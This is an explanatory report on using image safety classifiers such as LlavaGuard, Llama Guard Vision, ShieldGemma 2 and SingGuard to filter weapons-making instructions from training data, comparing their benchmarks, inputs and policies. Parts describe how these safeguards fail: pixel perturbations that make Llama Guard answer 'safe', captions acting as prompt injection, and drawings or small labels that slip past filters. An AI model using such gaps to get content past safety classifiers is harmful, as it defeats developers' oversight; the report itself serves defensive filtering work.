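# Using vision-language safety classifiers such as LlavaGuard and Llama Guard Vision to find weapons-making instructions in image training data

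## What these classifiers are and how screening training data differs from moderation

A vision-language safety classifier is an AI model that labels an image, usually as "safe" or "unsafe", according to a written set of rules. Two examples are LlavaGuard, from a group at the Technical University of Darmstadt, and Llama Guard Vision, from Meta. Companies mostly use these classifiers to moderate the pictures that people upload to a service, send to a chatbot or get from an image generator. A developer can also use one to screen a training corpus, the text and pictures from which a new AI model learns, and remove material before training begins. One reason is to keep the new model from learning how to make weapons, since drawings and photographs can contain instructions too.

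### How a guard model works

A vision-language model is a language model that also takes images as input and answers in text. Given a photograph and a rule, it can classify the photograph as breaking the rule or complying with it. A guard model is a model trained specifically to label content against a policy, which is the set of written rules in the prompt for what the operator forbids and allows.

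Meta set the pattern with a text classifier, described in *Llama Guard* (Inan, Upasani and colleagues, 2023). They fine-tuned Llama 2, an ordinary language model, by training it briefly on chat messages and replies that Meta's safety testers had labelled. Each example had four parts: the policy, an instruction to judge either the user's message or the AI's reply, the conversation, and the required output format. The first word of the output must be "safe" or "unsafe", and "unsafe" is followed by a list of the violated categories. Because a language model assigns a probability to every word it might write, the probability of "unsafe" can be used as a score. Whoever runs the classifier can choose how high that score must be before an item is flagged.

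A model trained this way could memorise Meta's categories and ignore the policy in the prompt. To prevent that, Inan and colleagues deleted the categories that the content violated from the prompt in some of the examples, and changed the correct label to "safe".

In *LlavaGuard*, Helff, Friedrich and colleagues (2024) applied the same recipe to images instead of conversations. Similarly, for some violating images, they changed the policy to permit the violated category and switched the label. A policy change that alters the correct label of an unchanged image is called a policy shift. LlavaGuard outputs a rating, a category and a rationale, which is a written explanation of the label.

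In an earlier workshop version of *LlavaGuard*, Helff, Friedrich and colleagues gave their policy to Llava-1.5-13b, an open vision-language model with no safety training, and it caught 15% of the violating images in the test set. The fine-tuned version caught 92%, but the share of harmless images wrongly flagged rose from about 2% to about 20%. A larger general model, Llava-1.6-34b, caught 86% with no safety training, so part of the gap was due to the smaller model's weakness.

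### From nudity detectors to written policies

Older image safety tools did not take a written policy as input. NudeNet, from 2019, detects only nudity. For anything broader, people had to look at the pictures. In *Large image datasets*, Birhane and Prabhu (2020) audited ImageNet, a standard research collection of more than a million labelled pictures. They used existing models to split it into smaller subsets, labelled those by hand, and listed 62 misogynistic images and 30 image classes in which children appear.

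Schramowski, Tauchmann and Kersting (2022), in *Can Machines Help Us Answering Question 16 in Datasheets*, automated more of the search with a classifier called Q16. It is named after a question in a documentation form for datasets, which asks whether the data might offend, threaten or cause anxiety. Q16 builds on CLIP, a model that turns images and sentences into lists of numbers that serve as coordinates, so that a picture and a fitting caption end up close together. Schramowski and colleagues used a database of pictures that 2,716 people had rated for morality to learn one point for "inappropriate" and one for its opposite. A new image gets the label of the nearer point.

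This reached 96% accuracy on the database itself. On ImageNet, Q16 flagged 40,501 images, and the classes with the most flags were gas masks, guillotines and revolvers. Schramowski and colleagues pointed out that such pictures may be suitable for training a general object classifier. They advised people to inspect and document what Q16 flags, but did not recommend removing specific images.

By 2024 the limits of fixed detectors were clear. *UnsafeBench* (Qu, Shen and colleagues, 2024) tested five of them, along with three general vision-language models, on about 10,000 images in 11 categories of unsafe content. NudeNet and the filter built into the image generator Stable Diffusion covered only sexual images. Q16 had the widest range of the five, but it applies a single standard of "bad" derived from its raters and from CLIP. The 11 categories did not include weapons, so a picture of a weapon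 would have to fall under violence or illegal activity.

Changing what a fixed detector flags requires collecting new images and retraining it. Inan and colleagues made the same criticism of text moderation tools, each of which enforced a single policy. Helff and colleagues called the older image classifiers rigid. For example, when they manually reviewed the ImageNet images that Q16 had flagged, they found that it failed to separate benign depictions of weapons from illegal ones.

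### Why filter training data for weapons knowledge

Filtering the training corpus aims to keep dangerous knowledge out of a model. The alternative is to let the model learn everything and then suppress the dangerous parts, either by training it to refuse or by "unlearning", which tries to erase knowledge from a finished model. Neither method is very reliable. In *Shaping capabilities with token-level data filtering*, Rathi and Radford (2026) review many studies in which cleverly worded prompts or a little further training brought the suppressed capability back. Developers of open-weight models cannot prevent that further training, because anyone can download and modify the models.

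The main public test of filtering training data is *Deep Ignorance* (O'Brien, Casper and colleagues, 2025), which trained language models with 6.9 billion parameters from scratch, with and without filtering. The filtering was meant to keep the models from learning about biological weapons, though for safety the study used harmless stand-in knowledge. First, a keyword list let through every document with fewer than two suspicious terms, about nine in ten. A small text classifier could then review the rest. The strictest version skipped the classifier and removed everything the keywords caught, which was 8.42% of the documents in the main training phase. EleutherAI's summary of *Deep Ignorance* says the pipeline covered more than 400 million documents. Filtering added less than 1% to the computation required.

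The filtered models resisted up to 10,000 steps of further training on 300 million tokens (word fragments) of the unwanted material. That was more than ten times what the best suppression methods withstood, and O'Brien and colleagues observed no loss of unrelated abilities. They acknowledge that 10,000 steps is not much for a determined attacker, and that a filtered model can still use dangerous information pasted into the prompt. They did not study images, and left models that handle several kinds of input to future work.

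Other text studies point the same way, with effects of very different size:

- Chen, Tucker and colleagues (2025), in *Enhancing Model Safety through Pretraining Data Filtering*, filtered for chemical, biological, radiological and nuclear weapons at Anthropic. Accuracy on a test of harmful knowledge fell from 33.7% to 30.8%, where guessing gives 25%.
- Rathi and Radford used medicine as their stand-in and found that filtering grew more effective as models got bigger.
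- Glarou and Jaggi (2026), in *DETER*, also with medicine, found that actively suppressing the topic during training on a filtered corpus made it over 20 times as costly, in training text, to relearn as filtering alone did.

Filtering toxic text has not given the same protection. O'Brien and colleagues suspect that filtering works better against precise knowledge, which comes from a small subset of documents, than against propensities such as rudeness or a willingness to comply. Instructions for making a weapon are precise knowledge, so if their guess carries over to images, removing those instructions should help far more than removing every image that contains a gun. None of these studies tested that, and the *International AI Safety Report 2026* (2026) lists high costs, filtering errors and damage to the dataset as reasons filtering is hard even for text.

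Most image corpora come with captions, but a text filter run on them misses images whose captions do not mention the harmful content. *Modal Aphasia* (2025) makes this point about nudity, and a weapon drawing captioned "Figure 3" would get through in the same way. Developers reveal little about what they do instead. OpenAI's *GPT-4o System Card* (2024) lists weapons of mass destruction among the targets of its general data filters, but for image-generation datasets it mentions only explicit content, such as sexual material.

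### What changes when a moderation tool screens a corpus

Dataset curation means choosing which items enter a training corpus by removing, keeping or labelling them. A guard model built for moderation can do part of this work, but under different conditions from those in moderation.

One difference from moderation is that training data has no user. Llama Guard is instructed to judge either the user's message or the AI's reply, and a picture from a web crawl is neither. In a chat, the request often makes an image's purpose clear. For example, a photograph of a pipe means something different with a plumbing question than with a question about explosives. In a training corpus, the only context is at most a caption and perhaps the image's source page.

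Training datasets can also be very large. LAION-5B, a public dataset, has 5.85 billion pairs of images and captions. A classifier that wrongly flags 1% of harmless images would flag more than 58 million of them, too many for any team of reviewers to check one by one.

A miss also has longer-lasting effects in training data screening than in moderation. When a chat filter misses something, the harm may stop at one conversation, and the operator can fix the filter the next day. An image that a training data filter misses is used to train the model, and developers are bad at removing knowledge from a trained model. Rathi and Radford warn that efficient learners might pick up a capability from just a few mislabelled examples. In their experiments, however, they could filter effectively even with poor classifiers by lowering the score needed for a flag and training the model with enough computing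 power, although they lost more data.

False alarms are easy to miss when screening training data because, unlike in moderation, there is no user to complain that a harmless picture was blocked. The model just never learns from the deleted image. Chen and colleagues found that an overly aggressive filter hurt chemistry and biology first. With images of weapons, the harmless material most likely to be lost is museum collections, news photography, engineering drawings and metalworking lessons.

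The one real advantage of curation over moderation is that nobody is waiting for an answer. A developer has time to run a second classifier over the flagged items, have people check a sample, or label doubtful images and decide about them later.

### Depiction and procedural hazard

A depiction is an image that shows a weapon or its use without teaching how to make one. A procedural hazard is content that helps a person carry out the steps of making a weapon, even if no weapon is visible. Four pictures illustrate the difference.

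A photograph of a rifle in a museum case is a depiction, even if the weapon fills the frame. It shows what the rifle looks like and perhaps when it was in service, but not how to make one. A war photograph of soldiers firing is also a depiction. It may well break a rule against violence, and a developer may have good reasons to remove it, but doing so would not keep weapons-making knowledge out of the model.

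A labelled assembly drawing of a weapon shows how the parts fit together. It is a procedural hazard because a reader can follow it, even though it contains no blood, threat or person and looks like furniture assembly instructions. The last picture is an ordinary workshop photograph of a bench, a pair of hands and a common tool. It shows one step in a series of instructions for making a weapon, but on its own, nobody could tell it from a photograph in a hobby magazine.

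A classifier that reacts to the sight of weapons misjudges all four images, flagging the museum and the battlefield and passing the drawing and the workshop photograph. Q16's gas masks and revolvers suggest that older tools tend to make these mistakes. A guard model with a written policy may catch the drawing, because the evidence is in the picture. The workshop photograph is harder because the accompanying text and neighbouring images are what make it hazardous.

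*Compositional Unalignment* (2026) offers some support for this from chat. The paper pairs photographs from COCO, a dataset of everyday scenes, with harmful questions written by a vision-language model, in ten categories that include weapons. It uses COCO so that any harm has to come from the combination of picture and question. Each photograph kept in the data appears twice, once with a question that a model should refuse and once with a harmless one, so no label for the photograph alone could be right in both cases.

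### Measuring a classifier

Work on these tools often uses five measures. Recall is the share of policy-violating items that the classifier flags. Precision is the share of flagged items that actually violate the policy. The false positive rate is the share of harmless items that the classifier flags. F1 is the harmonic mean of precision and recall, which is low if either one is low. Balanced accuracy is the average of recall and specificity, where specificity is the share of harmless items that the classifier passes.

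The table below compares a hypothetical classifier's results on a test set in which half of the images violate the policy and on a sample from a corpus in which one in a thousand does. In both cases, the classifier flags 80% of violating images and 2% of harmless ones.

| | How to calculate it | Test set (1,000 images, 500 violating) | Corpus sample (100,000 images, 100 violating) |
|---|---|---|---|
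| Violating, flagged | A | 400 | 80 |
| Violating, missed | B | 100 | 20 |
| Harmless, flagged | C | 10 | 1,998 |
| Harmless, passed | D | 490 | 97,902 |
| Recall | A ÷ (A + B) | 80% | 80% |
| False positive rate | C ÷ (C + D) | 2% | 2% |
| Balanced accuracy | (recall + specificity) ÷ 2 | 89% | 89% |
| Precision | A ÷ (A + C) | 98% | 4% |
| F1 | 2A ÷ (2A + B + C) | 0.88 | 0.07 |

Precision falls sharply in the corpus because harmless images outnumber violating ones by 999 to 1, so even a small error rate on harmless images produces far more false alarms than correct flags. Accuracy, the share of all images labeled correctly, would be useless here because a classifier that flags nothing scores 99.9% on the corpus sample.

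Published results mostly apply to conditions like those of the test set. Qu and colleagues scored classifiers on images that were 40% unsafe, and the best classifier, OpenAI's GPT-4V, reached an overall F1 of 0.71. That F1 does not carry over to a corpus where violations are rare. Recall and the false positive rate transfer better if the images are similar. On hateful images, Q16 missed 31% and wrongly flagged 17% of the harmless ones, while GPT-4V missed 14% but wrongly flagged 43%. A moderator might prefer GPT-4V on those figures, but a curator who used it to filter training data would lose over 40% of the harmless images.

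All of these measures also depend on people's judgments of the right answers. The three annotators in *UnsafeBench* had an agreement score of 0.47, where 1 is perfect agreement and 0 is the level expected by chance, so some of the classifiers' apparent errors may be differences of opinion.

A classifier with a high F1 on clean labels can still filter real training data poorly. The best classifier that Chen and colleagues built, a large model prompted with a written policy, scored 0.96 on synthetic test documents written by language models. A much smaller fine-tuned classifier scored 0.94. When they filtered real training data with the two in sequence, the resulting model scored slightly higher on the test of harmful knowledge than a model trained on unfiltered data, whereas filtering with the small classifier alone lowered the score. They suspect that the real documents differed too much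 from the synthetic ones.

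## Choosing a model and giving it the image in a form it can judge

For screening a training corpus, the input a guard model accepts matters more than its size or age. Some models take an image and a policy, so a curator can give them a picture from a web crawl as it is. Others are built for chats, and the curator has to invent a conversation around the picture to use them.

### Six guard models

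The Darmstadt group released LlavaGuard in two sizes, with 0.5 billion and 7 billion parameters. Its successor, QwenGuard, is available from the group's Hugging Face account, AIML-TUDA. *Llama Guard 3 Vision* (Chi, Karn and colleagues, 2024) introduced Meta's first guard model for images. Meta has since replaced it with Llama Guard 4, which is documented in *Model Cards & Prompt formats*. *ShieldGemma 2* (2025) describes Google's model, and *SingGuard* (2026) describes Ant Group's.

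| Guard model | Base model | What it judges | Images per request | What it returns |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| LlavaGuard (0.5B, 7B) | Llava-OneVision | An image | One | Rating, category and rationale, in the structured text format JSON |
| QwenGuard (3B) | Qwen2.5-VL | An image | One | The same three fields |
| Llama Guard 3 Vision (11B) | Llama 3.2 Vision | A user's message with an image, or the text reply to it | One | "safe", or "unsafe" with a list of categories |
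| Llama Guard 4 (12B) | Llama 4 Scout | A user's message with or without images, or the text reply to it | Several | "safe", or "unsafe" with a list of categories |
| ShieldGemma 2 (4B) | Gemma 3 | An image, against one rule at a time | One | A probability that the image breaks the rule |
| SingGuard (2B, 4B, 8B) | Probably Qwen3-VL | An image, a message, a reply or a combination | None, one or several | "safe" or "unsafe", usually with the broken rule, and reasoning if requested |

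LlavaGuard's 7B version can take a long policy because its context window (the most text and image data it can take at once) is 32,000 tokens. On the download page, AIML-TUDA asks users to accept that the model is meant for research, so a company should check the terms first. QwenGuard was trained on the same labelled images. AIML-TUDA reports that QwenGuard's rationales are better reasoned but gives no accuracy figures. QwenGuard's sample code stops the output after 128 tokens, which can cut a rationale short and leave the JSON incomplete. A script that searches only for the rating will still work, because the rating comes first.

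Llama Guard 4 is a cut-down version of Llama 4 Scout, a much larger model. According to NVIDIA's *Llama-Guard-4-12B Overview*, which reproduces Meta's description, each layer of Scout has one subnetwork that processes everything and sixteen specialised ones. Meta removed the sixteen and trained the remaining model to classify. Meta also warns that Llama Guard 4 does not support AI-generated images, which is a serious gap for anyone screening a recent web crawl.

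SingGuard has three modes. Fast mode outputs a label and the rule the content breaks. Slow mode works through the rules one by one before giving its final answer. Hybrid mode stops after the word "safe" or "unsafe" if that word was probable enough, and otherwise continues as in slow mode. A confident "unsafe" in hybrid mode therefore comes without a category, so a curator can't use that answer alone to separate weapons content from other unsafe content.

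Several newer guard models deserve a place in a trial:

- Piao (2026), in *Towards Policy Adaptive Image Guardrail Benchmark and Method*, presents SafeGuard-VL, an image guard trained to adapt to policies that it did not meet in training.
- *PolicyShiftGuard-7B* has a similar aim. It takes an image and a bundle of rules and returns "true" or "false" with a short reason.
- *SafeAtlas-VL* (2026), from August, adds another family and treats the image, the user's message and the reply as separate things to judge. It compares its models with Llama Guard 4, LlavaGuard 1.2 and a recent 4B model from NVIDIA, among others.

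*Omni-UBench* (2026), from October, tests guards that take audio and video as well as text and images.

Video needs a different approach because judging every frame is slow and a single frame may not show what is happening. *SafeWatch* (Chen, Pinto and colleagues, 2024) introduces a guard model for video and a dataset of 2 million videos in six harm categories. A small network first splits the video into events that may contain unsafe behaviour, and SafeWatch takes one frame from each. It processes each rule in the policy separately, so the order of the rules has no effect, and keeps only the parts of the frames most relevant to that rule. It outputs a description, a flag for each rule and an explanation. In the paper's tests, one frame per event gave the best balance of accuracy and speed. This sampling might work badly for a calm workshop demonstration, where nothing looks unsafe and the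 hazard lies in the sequence of steps.

### What happens when a conversation classifier gets a lone image

Chi and colleagues write that Llama Guard 3 Vision is "not meant to be used as an image safety classifier". Meta gives the same warning about Llama Guard 4, which evaluates a message's text and image together.

Helff and colleagues tried Llama Guard 3 Vision on images anyway. Their test set has 824 items, each an image paired with a policy, and the published percentages imply that 360 of the images violate their paired policy. Llama Guard 3 Vision flagged two of the 360, a recall of 0.56%. The table gives their full comparison, plus false positive rates, which they did not report but which follow from balanced accuracy and recall.

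| Model | Balanced accuracy | Recall | Precision | False positive rate | Policy exception score |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Llava-OneVision 0.5B, no safety training | 52.00% | 4.23% | 90.00% | 0.2% | 68.07% |
| Llava-OneVision 7B, no safety training | 60.81% | 29.17% | 75.00% | 7.6% | 66.03% |
| GPT-4o | 72.92% | 55.99% | 81.05% | 10.2% | 77.29% |
| Llama Guard 3 Vision | 50.28% | 0.56% | 100.00% | 0.0% | 66.92% |
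| OpenAI's omni-moderation | 66.92% | 45.24% | 47.50% | 11.4% | 60.23% |
| ImageGuard | 70.98% | 83.33% | 60.98% | 41.4% | 27.00% |
| LlavaGuard 0.5B | 88.70% | 86.67% | 87.89% | 9.3% | 87.10% |
| LlavaGuard 7B | 90.84% | 91.39% | 87.97% | 9.7% | 89.85% |

The small LlavaGuard comes within about two points of the large one on balanced accuracy, so it is a reasonable choice when computing time is short. Its false positive rate of about 9% comes from a test set that is harder than a corpus, because the "harmless" items include images that would normally break the policy, paired with a version of the policy that permits them. That rate would be far too high for a corpus of billions of images. But when Helff and colleagues ran LlavaGuard on the 1.3 million pictures in ImageNet, it flagged 1.5% of them in total, so the false positive rate there cannot have been much above 1.5%.

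The policy exception score in the last column is the harmonic mean of balanced accuracy and the share of policy shifts that the model gets right. The correct answer in every shift is "safe", so a model that always answers "safe" gets full marks on the second part. This is how Llama Guard 3 Vision reaches 67% while missing nearly all unsafe images.

*SingGuard* also tested models on images alone, including one set for detecting weapons. Llama Guard 3 Vision had an F1 of 0.0025 on that set, Llama Guard 4 had 0.66, ShieldGemma 2 had 0.76 and LlavaGuard had 0.92. The three SingGuard models scored between 0.95 and 0.98.

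That ranking measures how well a model recognises depictions of weapons, rather than instructions for making them, because the weapons pictures come from Open Images, a public collection of ordinary photographs. A model that scores 0.98 may well flag a photograph of a rifle in a museum case. Meta's policy covers helping someone make a weapon, so it treats a plain photograph of a rifle as safe. Some of Llama Guard 3 Vision's failure on this test may therefore be a correct application of a different rule.

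A difference in rules doesn't explain the Darmstadt result as easily, because that test set covers nine kinds of harm, including nudity and sexual content. *SingGuard* measured an F1 of 0.83 for Llama Guard 3 Vision on a set of pornographic images, so the model does respond to some pictures without text. The two groups used different images and probably different prompts, so the exact figure of 0.56% may not carry over to another set-up. Still, nothing here suggests that the model is a good choice for screening images on their own.

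On conversations it does much better. Chi and colleagues tested it on Meta's own data, once on users' messages and once on AI replies:

| Llama Guard 3 Vision on Meta's test | Precision | Recall | F1 | False positive rate |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| User's message and image | 0.891 | 0.623 | 0.733 | 5.2% |
| Text reply, with the message and image as context | 0.961 | 0.916 | 0.938 | 1.6% |

GPT-4o reached an F1 of only about 0.66 on either task, partly because it wrongly flagged far more harmless content. Chi and colleagues attribute Llama Guard 3 Vision's lower score on messages than on replies to ambiguity. For example, if a user asks "how do I buy this" beside a picture of several objects, the right label depends on which object the user means. They advise judging the reply instead when messages are ambiguous. Llama Guard 3 Vision's best category on replies was indiscriminate weapons (chemical,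 biological, radiological, nuclear and high-yield explosive weapons), with an F1 of 0.995.

These figures may overstate performance. NVIDIA lists a recall of 41% for Llama Guard 4 on a later in-house Meta test of replies to messages with a single image, and says this is 10 points better than Llama Guard 3 Vision. That puts the older model's recall at about 31%, compared with 91.6% in 2024. The later test's equal weighting of categories cannot explain the drop, because the model's F1 in 2024 was at least 0.69 in every category, so the later test must contain much harder examples. Since recall differs by about 60 points between Meta's two tests, neither is a safe guide to how the model will perform on a web crawl.

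### Every developer's model does best on that developer's policy

LlavaGuard ranks first in the Darmstadt comparison, while ShieldGemma 2 ranks first in Google's. The *ShieldGemma 2* team tested models on about 500 generated images for each of its three rules. On the dangerous content rule, which covers building firearms and explosives, ShieldGemma 2 had an F1 of 0.937. LlavaGuard 7B had an F1 of 0.858 when prompted with Google's rule and 0.803 with its own policy.

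The last of those scores is worse than it looks. Two thirds of the images in that test violate the rule, and LlavaGuard had 67% precision and 100% recall, which is what a classifier would get by flagging every image. Google's *ShieldGemma model card* lists a different result for LlavaGuard on what appears to be the same test, with an F1 of 0.557 and a recall of 47.2%, meaning it missed more than half of the violating images. These results conflict so much that they support hardly any conclusion about LlavaGuard.

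Google's test also favours its own model in less obvious ways. The test images came from an in-house image-generation pipeline like the one that supplied part of the model's training data. The *ShieldGemma 2* team also chose the best cut-off score for its own model and for Gemma 3 without the extra training, while LlavaGuard was scored on yes-or-no answers.

The team then used Google's policy to relabel 603 images from UnsafeBench, an outside test set by Qu and colleagues. On dangerous content, ShieldGemma 2 wrongly flagged 11% of the harmless images, and LlavaGuard with Google's rule flagged 31%. Gemma 3, with no safety training, flagged 6%, but its recall was 80%, compared with 100% for ShieldGemma 2. The images in this category came from UnsafeBench's self-harm section, so these results have little bearing on weapons.

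SingGuard did best in tests by its developer, Ant Group. The 4B model averaged an F1 of 0.91 over six sets of images without text, compared with 0.78 for LlavaGuard and 0.71 for ShieldGemma 2. Ant Group also built a benchmark of 40,663 images, including many harmless ones on sensitive subjects such as medicine and art. SingGuard 8B caught 96% of the violating images there, and its precision of 70% implies that it wrongly flagged about 15% of the harmless ones. Llama Guard 4 caught 53% and wrongly flagged about 8%, which is better than Meta's warning would suggest. The figures for SingGuard 4B on this benchmark are probably a copying error, because they are identical to its figures on a multilingual text test and inconsistent with the number of images.

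Even when everyone acts in good faith, a model trained on one definition of harm will score lower on a benchmark labeled according to another. NVIDIA notes that Meta leaves competitors out of its Llama Guard 4 results for this reason. A curator therefore can't rely on any published ranking to determine which model will best find weapons-making instructions.

For images with no useful text beside them, LlavaGuard 7B, ShieldGemma 2 and SingGuard are the obvious models to test on a few hundred labelled examples. Llama Guard 4 is worth adding if the corpus keeps images together with their surrounding text.

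### Three ways to present a corpus item

A corpus item is usually an image with a caption, and a curator can give it to a guard model in at least three forms.

**The image alone.** LlavaGuard, QwenGuard and ShieldGemma 2 are designed to judge an image on its own, and SingGuard accepts an image with an empty message. This form has the best evidence behind it. Besides the tests above, Helff and colleagues ran LlavaGuard on ImageNet and three other large image collections. With either version of Llama Guard, this form requires a user message with no text, which Meta advises against. Classifiers given only the image will miss items like the workshop photograph, where only the accompanying text reveals the hazard.

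A curator can submit the image with its caption as the user's message. Llama Guard and SingGuard accept this form, and their developers have tested it thoroughly on chat messages, but it is unknown whether the results hold for captions. Most of the test messages ask for something, and the guard model learned to detect harmful requests, whereas a caption such as "Exploded view, figure 3" requests nothing. A curator could add a neutral sentence before the caption saying that the image appeared with it on a web page. This might plausibly help, but none of these developers reports trying it.

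SingGuard seems best suited to this form. It is instructed to judge the picture and the message together, even when each is harmless alone. *SingGuard* includes attack examples in which a harmful purpose emerges only from the combination. On the part of its benchmark that contains them, SingGuard 8B caught 92% of violating items and Llama Guard 4 caught 68%. The workshop photograph with a revealing caption is a similar problem, but it may be easier because the caption's writer had no reason to hide its meaning.

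Adding captions to the input of a model built for images could make it less accurate. In Ant Group's tests, LlavaGuard's average F1 was 0.78 on images alone and 0.49 on benchmarks that combine images with text. The benchmarks differ, so the text may not explain the whole gap, but LlavaGuard's training data did not include captions. Captions from the web could also contain text that the model treats as an instruction. NVIDIA warns that Llama Guard 4 may be vulnerable to this problem, known as prompt injection.

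**The curator can put the image in the user's message and the caption in the AI's reply**, adding a neutral question to the message, such as "What does this picture show?" This arrangement is untested, but it is appealing because Llama Guard 3 Vision is far better at judging replies than messages, and a caption resembles an answer more than a request.

An experiment on attacks suggests that Llama Guard 3 Vision would judge images poorly if it were asked to classify the reply instead of the user's message. Chi and colleagues altered the pixels of images in 100 harmful conversations to make the model answer "safe". Changes of at most 8 brightness levels out of 255 raised the share wrongly called safe from 21% to 70% when the model judged the user's message, but only from 6% to 22% when it judged the reply. With no limit on the changes, the share for replies was still only 27%. Chi and colleagues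 conclude, as these results suggest, that the model's verdict on a reply depends mostly on the reply's text.

Relying mainly on text is a strength when a classifier screens chats, but in a training corpus it means that a detailed assembly drawing with a bland caption will probably pass. The curator would be running an expensive vision model mostly to filter captions.

It might help to have a general vision-language model describe the image and copy out any text in it, then use that description as the reply. Llama Guard would then have the relevant facts in the part of its input that matters most. But a text-only guard model could judge the same description, and Chi and colleagues recommend other Llama Guard models for text. Describing the image first also requires two model runs per image, and it fails whenever the description leaves out the important detail.

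Some corpora keep whole web pages, with text and pictures in their original order. Only Llama Guard 4 and SingGuard can take several pictures at once, so they can classify a page of instructions with four photographs as a unit. NVIDIA reports that Llama Guard 4 has 61% recall and a 9% false positive rate on messages with several images. It says most of the test messages had about three images, so recall on long illustrated manuals could be quite different.

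### Turning "Yes" or "No" into a score

ShieldGemma 2 returns a number between 0 and 1 instead of a bare label. Its prompt contains one rule, asks whether the image violates it, and requires an answer that starts with "Yes" or "No". The software never needs to generate the answer. It reads off how likely the model was to write each word and calculates:

score = [exp(LL(Yes) / T) + α] ÷ [exp(LL(Yes) / T) + exp(LL(No) / T) + 2α]

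LL is the log likelihood, the natural logarithm of the probability the model gives to a word, and exp reverses the logarithm. The user sets two constants, α and the temperature T. With T at 1 and α at 0, the formula reduces to the probability of "Yes" divided by the combined probability of "Yes" and "No".

Suppose the model assigns a drawing a probability of 0.30 for "Yes" and 0.60 for "No", with the remaining 0.10 spread over other words. The log likelihoods are about −1.20 and −0.51. With the simple settings, the score is 0.30 ÷ 0.90, or 0.33. A curator would keep the drawing if the flagging threshold were 0.5 but send it for review if the threshold were 0.3.

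Raising T to 2 replaces each probability with its square root. The score becomes 0.548 ÷ 1.322, or 0.41, which is closer to 0.5. If α is 0, changing T never changes which of two images scores higher, so T matters only when someone compares scores with a fixed cut-off.

The constant α matters most when the model gives little probability to either word. If "Yes" has a probability of 0.03 and "No" has 0.01, the simple formula gives a confident score of 0.75, even though the two words have a total probability of only 0.04. With α at 0.1, the score is 0.13 ÷ 0.24, or 0.54, which better reflects the uncertainty.

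The score is not the probability that the image is a violation, since violations are far rarer in most corpora than in Google's test data. A curator has to choose the cut-off using labelled examples from the corpus. The cut-off hardly mattered on Google's own test, where *ShieldGemma 2* reports that using the plain "Yes" or "No" lowered F1 by only 0.8%.

Other guard models can produce scores in the same way. SingGuard's hybrid mode compares the probabilities of "safe" and "unsafe", using the simple version of the formula, to decide whether to stop. LlavaGuard returns only a label, and Helff and colleagues leave the choice of threshold to future work. In principle, a user can read the probabilities at the point where LlavaGuard writes its rating. If "unsafe" is more than one token, the comparison has to use the first token of each rating.

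### Small labels and text inside the picture

These models are least suited to diagrams, scanned pages and annotated photographs, which are the pictures most likely to teach someone how to make a weapon. None of the main test sets above consists of technical drawings.

Resolution is one reason. Llama Guard 3 Vision rescales every image into four chunks of 560 by 560 pixels, and Chi and colleagues caution that accuracy may vary with the size of the original. If the four chunks form a square, the whole image must fit within 1,120 by 1,120 pixels. An A3 engineering drawing scanned at 300 dots per inch is 4,961 pixels on its long side, so it would shrink by a factor of about 4.4, and lettering 2.5 millimetres high would go from 30 pixels to about 7. The object's outline would survive, but the part names and dimensions, which may be what makes the drawing useful to a builder, would become hard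 or impossible to read.

Llama Guard 4 instead cuts large images into tiles of 336 by 336 pixels and adds a small copy of the whole image. Meta notes that larger images produce more tokens, so more detail should survive. That should help with labels, although Meta reports no test of it.

Text in the picture is a separate problem, even when it is large enough to read. *ShieldGemma 2* excludes images in which text and picture are harmful only in combination, such as a harmless photograph with an overlaid sentence that changes its meaning. It also excludes interleaved sequences of text and images. Many procedural hazards take one of these two forms, such as an annotated photograph of ordinary parts or an illustrated set of instructions. ShieldGemma 2's rule against dangerous content mentions building firearms, but the model may not be able to apply it to a page of captioned steps.

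The nearest available test of text in pictures uses hateful memes, which combine a photograph with a few words in large type. *SingGuard* reports that LlavaGuard's F1 was 0.66 on memes, compared with 0.99 on pictures of violence. ShieldGemma 2 reached 0.82 on memes despite its stated limits. These scores probably overstate how well the models would do on technical material, because a parts diagram may have forty words in small type.

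One possible remedy is to cut each large picture into overlapping pieces, judge every piece at full resolution so that the labels are legible, and flag the picture if any piece is flagged. This would increase false alarms. If a classifier wrongly flags 2% of harmless pieces and its errors are independent, it will flag about 11% of harmless pictures cut into six. The classifier should also judge the whole picture, because a piece may look harmless without the title or the rest of the assembly. For scanned pages, extracting the text with character-recognition software and running a text classifier on it takes less compute, but this can't detect drawings that explain a procedure without words.

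## What the built-in policies say about weapons

A guard model that can read every label on a weapon drawing will still pass the drawing if its policy doesn't forbid it. Each developer supplies a default policy, which most people will probably run before writing their own. The default matters even to someone who replaces it, because the developers used it to label most of their training images. Piao (2026) notes in a supplement that the Darmstadt group advertised LlavaGuard as configurable but trained and tested it entirely within its own nine categories.

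The table lists the rules that come closest to covering weapons-making instructions. It includes OpenAI's moderation endpoint, a free online service that scores text and images for several kinds of harm.

| Rule | Object | Must the content show bad intent? | Does it name making a weapon? | How much detail is too much? | Does it apply to a lone image? |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| LlavaGuard O6, weapons or substance abuse | Illegal weapons, illegal drugs, promotion of alcohol, tobacco and cannabis | Yes, for weapons | No, only making illegal substances | Detailed instructions, for substances only | Yes |
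| LlavaGuard O5, criminal planning | Crimes such as theft, kidnapping and financial crime | No | No | Enough to serve as a "roadmap" for crimes | Yes |
| Llama Guard S9, indiscriminate weapons | Chemical, biological, radiological, nuclear and high-yield explosive weapons | No | Yes | Not stated | No, written for chats |
| Llama Guard S2, non-violent crimes | Many crimes, including weapons crimes | No | Yes, unlicensed firearms | Not stated | No, written for chats |
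| ShieldGemma 2, dangerous content | Activities that could cause real-world harm | No | Yes, firearms and explosive devices | Not stated | Yes |
| OpenAI, "illicit" and "illicit/violent" | Illicit acts, with or without violence or procuring a weapon | No | No | Any advice or instruction | No, text only |
| SingGuard, default category B | Violent crime, weapons, other crimes, public-safety threats | No | No | Not stated | Yes |
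| SingGuard, detailed categories B3 and B4 | Weapons, dangerous chemicals, weapons of mass destruction | No | Yes | Not stated | Yes, but the default prompt omits them |

### Intent and legality are hard to see in a picture

LlavaGuard's category O6 forbids content of "illegal weapons with the intent to promote violence or harm". A drawing of weapon parts on a white page shows neither intent nor whether the weapon is illegal, which depends on the country and the owner. O6 also allows "weapons used in a legal and safe context" with no sign of violence. That describes a tidy assembly drawing fairly well, so a model that applied O6 literally would pass it. In the 2024 workshop version, Helff and colleagues titled the category "Illegal Weapons or Substance Abuse". The current title omits "Illegal", but the rule still applies only to illegal weapons.

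O6 treats depictions of weapons sensibly. One of the group's example images, of a soldier with a rifle, is labeled safe on the rationale that the scene looks like a military or police operation and nothing in it promotes violence. A vision-language model wrote that rationale to fit a human annotator's label, so the example shows how the annotators read O6 and does not test LlavaGuard.

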